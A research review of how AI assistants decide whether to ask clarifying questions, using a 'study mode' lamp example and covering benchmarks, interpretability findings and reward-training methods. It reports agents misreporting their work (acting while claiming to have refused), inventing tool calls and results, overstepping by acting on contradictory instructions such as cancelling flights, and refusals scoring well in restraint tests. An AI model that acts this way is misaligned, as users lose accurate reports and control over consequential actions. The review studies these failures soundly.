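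Over the whole benchmark, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. If the two abilities were independent, agents would get both tasks in a pair right about 48% of the time (0.806 × 0.591), slightly more often than they did. Being able to do a task evidently doesn't help a model recognise when it shouldn't. Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at acting (90.5%, against 65.4% for holding back), while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the benchmark that was better at holding back, though only slightly (79.0%, against 76.5%).

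Agents failed in three ways on the tasks where they should have held back:

- In 19.7% of runs, they went ahead and gave no sign of a problem.
- In 17.8%, they didn't take the action but also neither refused nor asked, so the user had nothing to respond to.
- In 2.6%, they acted and also claimed to have refused or held back.

An agent can point out a problem too late for the warning to help. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In the categories where the problem appears only during the task, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had returned the warning sign. Agents were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

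Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally correct, which suits a test of restraint. But their scores are only an upper limit on how well an agent would do as a teachable assistant, because an agent that refuses to set "study mode" gets full marks without learning what the phrase means.

### Conflicting results on missing tools

The two agent tests gave conflicting results on whether missing details or missing tools are easier to notice. In the diagnostic, most general-purpose models recognised missing details more often than missing tools. In the paired tasks, missing tools were the easiest category. GPT-5, for example, asked for a missing detail in 97.5% of conversations in the diagnostic and refused in 40.0% when a tool was missing, but in the paired tasks it scored 41.3% on missing parameters and 72.8% on insufficient tools. GPT-5.4 did better on missing tools in both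 tests.

The scoring may explain part of this. Only the paired tasks count a question as a correct response to a missing tool. The diagnostic, unlike the paired tasks, also gives credit for a question at any point in the conversation, even after the agent has acted on an invented value. Another possible reason is that a missing tool on the leaderboard often affects only one of several steps, so the agent can skip that step and carry on, as Qwen3-8B did with the fuel. Neither paper compares its results with the other's, so these explanations are untested.

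A team therefore can't assume that a model will ask as often in its own assistant as it did on a public benchmark. It needs to test the assistant with its own pairs of requests, such as "set the living room light to study mode" from a user who has defined "study mode" and from one who hasn't.

### What developers report about newer models

For newer models, the evidence comes mainly from the companies that make them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a request needed a tool the model didn't have, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often made up a tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. When the request referred to a missing attachment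 or contained an unfilled blank, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of cases.

The rate of honest answers to questions with a false premise rose much less, from 76.0% for Opus 4.6 to 80.0%. These questions resemble the "study mode" case more than a missing attachment does, because the request looks complete.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a similar contrast. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs it had not received. But when answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

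OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks the user a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can send a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits before making consequential decisions.

This policy is reasonable for a single task. But a lamp's brightness is a routine gap by most standards, so a model that ignores how useful an answer would be in later tasks would probably guess every time and never learn what "study mode" means.

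### A signal of familiarity inside the model

Language models do contain something like the old lookup. In their work on familiar and unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name signal also interferes with recall by disrupting attention heads, the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name forward to the point where the answer begins. They could also make the model invent details about unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

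The signals were already present in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that training for conversation reused an existing mechanism.

Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude in 2025. A circuit in the model makes "I don't know" its default reply. When the model recognises a name, features for known names suppress that circuit and the model answers. The researchers think many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the circuit but the model lacks the requested fact, so it makes one up.

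If the mechanism extends from names to ordinary phrases, "study mode" could also suppress the default, because the phrase can seem familiar whatever this user means by it. The same mechanism might explain why invented terms that read naturally fooled models a little more often, although Jung and Gonen did not look inside the models to check.

As Brzezinka's tests suggested, a model can have a correct signal without acting on it. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a clear internal representation of whether a question can be answered, but that this is separate from its tendency to abstain. Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers fit this pattern, since it explained hundreds of terms that it would not accept as real when asked directly. Improving detection would not be enough for such a model, which also has to learn to act on what it detects.

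## Training and instructing language models to ask

A developer can try to make a model ask questions by instructing or training it. Either way, the developer must first decide which gaps the model should ask about and which it should fill with an assumption.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the first edition's defaults. By February 2025, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the newer wording, a model could set the lamp to 60% and tell the user it assumed that was study mode, without asking a question.

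OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should stay within what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the model should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate.

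By this reasoning, a model should ask questions mainly to prevent harmful actions. Like GPT-6 Astra's policy of filling routine gaps, this reasoning doesn't account for how useful an answer would be later, so a model would have little reason to ask about "study mode".

The August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes address failures in the 2026 tests, in which models explained terms that don't exist and carried on when a tool was missing.

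### Why prompts produce constant or vague questions

The simplest way to apply such a rule is to put it in the model's instructions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) compared several prompts with their own training method, CIGAsk, on 1,952 questions about financial tables. Some of the questions left out a necessary detail, such as the year. F1 here measures how much the wording of the final answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

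| Method | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 31.2 |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 17.7 |
| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 58.1 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

A model instructed to ask first will ask about every request. If it is told to choose whether to ask, it must judge which requests are ambiguous. One model given that choice asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. Training it on about 1,300 example conversations improved its answers, but it stopped asking questions.

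The prompted model's questions were also vague. When a user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years, the model asked for more context. The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After CIGAsk training, the model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly. A model can ask for more context in any conversation without having identified what information is missing.

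The ask-first prompt does better when every request is incomplete, as in the AskBench benchmark, where it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 49.1%. A team that tests a prompt only on incomplete requests could therefore choose one that makes an assistant very frustrating in ordinary use.

Both experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be better at deciding when to ask. For a lamp, the developer can also move most of that decision from the prompt to a program, though neither paper tested this. The program can check whether "study mode" is among the device's settings or the user's stored definitions and, if it is in neither, tell the model to ask what the phrase means.

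### People are inconsistent examples

Another option is to train a model on the questions people ask one another. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) examined a game in which one player describes a picture and another draws it from ready-made figures. In 2,274 opening instructions, the first player mentioned a figure without giving its size. The drawer replied with a question only 23% of the time, and 27% of those questions were about size, so the drawer asked about the missing detail in roughly 6% of cases.

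People who are missing a detail may guess it, or expect it to come up later, instead of asking. A model that copies them will learn to ask in some cases but not in nearly identical ones. A program trained on people's decisions about when to ask predicted them poorly, with an average precision of 0.35. Testoni and Fernández had a drawing program ask when its uncertainty passed a threshold. It reproduced pictures more accurately than several alternatives, including one that had learned from people when to ask.

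### Rewards from a checklist

The newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model produces several replies to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer needs a score that distinguishes useful questions from useless ones, but no longer needs examples of perfect questions.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, get this score from a rubric, a checklist of the details missing from a question. They take a question with a known answer and have a language model remove or blur important details. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A second language model plays the user, reveals only the details the assistant asks about, and marks which rubric items each of the assistant's questions covers.

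| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 400 incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The trained model obtained every missing detail before giving 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 12.4% of its answers but still got 56.7% of the questions right, so many of the removed details can't have been essential.

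The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the share of clear tasks it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages for clear tasks are all multiples of 1/8, so the test probably had only eight such tasks, and the model asked about three of them. One would still expect more needless questions after this training, because the rewards penalise an early answer more than a useless question. The training set consisted of questions with something missing, so the model had no practice at recognising a complete one.

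Zhao and colleagues trained another version to correct false claims in users' questions. It corrected every false claim before giving 89.4% of its answers, up from 18.8%, but in 46.3% of conversations it kept asking questions after it had settled everything.

### Credit for what the reply adds

A rubric has to list what is missing from every training request. CIGAsk needs only the correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. It gives a question credit according to how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer:

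credit = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)]

A frozen copy of the model calculates both likelihoods. Both calculations use the same conversation, including the question, but the second leaves out the reply. The difference in brackets is limited to between −0.5 and 2.0.

Suppose the correct answer is "50% brightness", and the frozen model initially gives it a likelihood of 5%. The assistant asks "What brightness is study mode?", the user says "50%", and the likelihood rises to 80%. The log-likelihood therefore increases by log 0.80 − log 0.05 = 2.77, which the cap reduces to 2.0, so the question earns 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60.

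If the assistant had asked "Can you tell me more?" and the user had said "I want it for studying", the likelihood might have risen only to 6%. The difference would be −2.81 − (−3.00), or about 0.18 using unrounded values, and the credit would be about 0.05. The first question gets eleven times as much credit, although both are grammatical and polite.

The frozen copy keeps the scale fixed during training. When Li and colleagues used the current version of the model instead, answer F1 fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

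This credit can't teach a model to start asking, because a conversation without a question earns none. A second reward therefore depends on whether the model asked at all:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The researchers then removed each reward in turn.

| Rewards besides answer quality | Answer F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
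|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Signed reward only | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Credit for the reply only | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The signed reward mainly causes the model to ask, while the credit makes its questions more useful. But adding the credit raised the rate of needless questions from 16.7% to 26.0%. One possible reason is that the model loses 0.30 for asking about a clear request but can gain up to 0.60 in credit. If the reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer from 30% to 90%, the model gains 0.33, more than the penalty. This comparison is rough because training rescales the two rewards separately before combining them. A developer could test the explanation by giving no credit for questions about clear requests.

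About 16% of requests in this collection are ambiguous. If the test had the same share, it would contain about 312 ambiguous requests and 1,640 clear ones, and the model would ask a question for about 272 of the ambiguous requests and 426 of the clear ones. The question would be unnecessary in roughly 61% of the conversations where the model asked one, even though the model is far more likely to ask when a request is ambiguous.

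### A separate model that decides whether to ask

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and add a small model, the clarifier, that asks questions on its behalf. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then asks the user a question or stays silent. For example, a failed search for an order may reveal that the user left out a detail. They tested the clarifier on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service simulation τ²-bench.

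Its reward resembles the CIGAsk credit, but it measures the likelihood of the user's whole goal instead of a short answer:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal, after the question and reply) − log P(goal, before them)]

L is the number of tokens in the description of the goal, so long goals don't produce larger rewards just by being long. The clarifier gets a reward of zero if it stays silent. A question that brings in irrelevant material can make the goal less likely and get a negative reward, so staying silent is sometimes better than asking. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more likely.

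Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added a net 0.3 steps, because some questions saved the agent from mistaken steps. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%.

The gain is less certain than the average suggests. It was 1.4 points on 115 shop tasks and 5.4 points on 50 airline tasks, and the published average gives the two sets equal weight. Counting every task equally, the gain is about 2.6 points. At least one agent also had little room to improve. It succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier, and 18% with complete instructions, so most of its failures had causes other than vague instructions.

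Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model rated as good. With the same agent, the success rate fell to 13.2%, below the rate with no questions. A question can therefore be rated as good without helping with the task.

### Tracking which candidates remain

Sometimes the assistant knows every possible meaning of a request and only has to find the right one. For example, a customer in a shop might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) presents BACE, a method that keeps a list of the candidates still consistent with the user's replies. If the customer says the jacket is on the left, BACE removes those on the right.

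At each turn in BACE, a frozen language model writes one question and one answer. A small trained network, the chooser, estimates the value of each from the conversation and the remaining candidates, and BACE uses whichever has the higher estimate. A correct answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

With two equally likely jackets, an immediate guess is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly is worth 0.9. With four jackets, guessing is worth −0.5, while asking two questions that each halve the list and then answering correctly is worth 0.8. Because each question lowers the value by only 0.1, the assistant should keep asking as long as the replies narrow the list.

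BACE learned to ask while more than one candidate was left, a rule that a developer could have written by hand. More than 99% of its decisions followed this rule. BACE earned an average reward of 0.940, compared with 0.938 for the language model alone after training on ideal sequences of questions. The untrained model earned 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking, partly because many of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart.

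BACE's advantage is clearer in the 48 test episodes that needed at least three questions or that questions could not settle. It asked the ideal number in 83.3% of them, compared with 66.7% for the trained language model. But the test made it easy to decide whether to ask, because the list of candidates contained only one item whenever the request was clear. A real assistant would have to build that list itself.

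### When in a task a question still helps

In a long task, a good question can come too late. An agent might spend 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information and that it can't undo. If that share is 40%, the answer keeps at most 60% of its original value.

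To measure the effect, they removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back at set points, without the agent asking for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the instructions didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

| Tasks | Missing | Never supplied | At 10% of the task | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
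|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks | Goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool tasks | Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair | Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair | Input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In Gulati and colleagues' short tool tasks, information about the goal lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. In their code-repair tasks, however, late information still raised success by 12 to 25 points, which contradicts their conclusion that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest drop below the baseline, from 33% to 25%, was a difference of about two cases out of 28.

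In simulated office work, models asked questions late or not at all when left to decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

This experiment doesn't measure how much the answer to a teaching question helps with later requests. If the assistant learns what "study mode" means only after the user has finished studying, it can still use the answer the next time the user asks for study mode.

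### From missing details to new meanings

AskBench, CIGAsk and the τ-bench clarifier train a model to obtain a missing detail, such as a year or an order number, and BACE chooses among known candidates. None of these methods trains a model to learn a new meaning. If a user asked for "study mode" on a lamp that came with reading, film and night modes, BACE would narrow the list to one of those three, although the user means none of them.

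The rewards also cover only the current conversation. If the user would answer "50%" to either question, CIGAsk would reward "What brightness would you like?" and "What brightness is study mode?" almost equally, although only the second asks the user to teach the assistant what "study mode" means.

A developer could correct this by training on pairs of conversations. In the first, the user asks for study mode, and the assistant may ask a question and store the answer. In the second, the user asks for study mode in another room, and the assistant has only what it stored. The developer would then reward the question by how much it increases the likelihood of "50% brightness" in the second conversation. The training set should also include phrases the user never repeats, so that the model doesn't learn to ask about everything.

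Guessing is less attractive when later uses of the same phrase are counted. Under BACE's rewards, a guess that is right with probability p is worth 2p − 1 on average, and a successful question is worth 0.9, so guessing is better only when p is above 95%. If the user says the phrase four times and the assistant repeats its first guess, guessing is worth 4 × (2p − 1). Asking once and then choosing the correct setting all four times is worth 3.9, so guessing is better only when p is above 98.75%.

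The evidence that systems can learn new meanings comes from separate work on Voxelurn, TeachMe and Amazon's system. All three reuse what people have taught them, but their developers did not train them to base their questions on how useful a definition would be later. The 2026 reward methods have not yet been tested for that purpose.

They would also need more realistic users. In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o played the user and had exact information about what the user wanted. BACE used a scripted user that always answered correctly.

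### Acting first and stating the assumption

Asking fewer questions can be better for both the user and the agent. Questions interrupt people, and Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research on office work in which the harm depended on when the interruption came. Too many questions can also make the agent less successful. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits as extra exchanges filled the conversation with irrelevant text. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that models should often ask questions before giving advice, but it also warns that they must not become annoying.

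For a reversible action, the assistant can instead act and state its assumption: "I've set the light to 60% for study mode." The user gets a usable light immediately and has to speak only if 60% is wrong. This is consistent with OpenAI's preference for reversible actions, and stating the assumption lets the user notice a mistake.

Stating an assumption relies on the user to object if it is wrong, and people seldom objected in the 2024 home study. Users should correct a stated assumption more often than an unannounced mistake, but they may have to do so much more often for it to work as well as a question.

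With the values used earlier for "study mode" (four uses worth 1 each, and a cost of 1 for the user's effort), a question that gets a usable answer is worth 3. A correct guess is worth 4. A wrong guess is worth 3 if the user corrects it, since the correction also costs 1, and 0 if the user says nothing and the assistant keeps using the wrong value. With g as the chance of a correct guess and s as the share of wrong guesses that users correct, acting first is worth:

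4g + 3(1 − g)s

| Chance that the guess is right | Share of wrong guesses users must correct for acting first to match asking |
|---|---|
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 0% |

Acting first therefore suits phrases the assistant can usually guess, such as "a bit brighter". For a private phrase, it works only if users are very attentive. Acting first becomes a better option relative to asking if the phrase will come up only once.

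The assistant can combine the two by setting the lamp to 60% and saying, "I've tried 60%. What brightness is study mode?" The user gets light right away, and if they reply "50%", the assistant can correct the lamp and learn what "study mode" means. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant should leave the lamp at 60% but not store that as the user's definition, because silence may only mean that the user has started studying.
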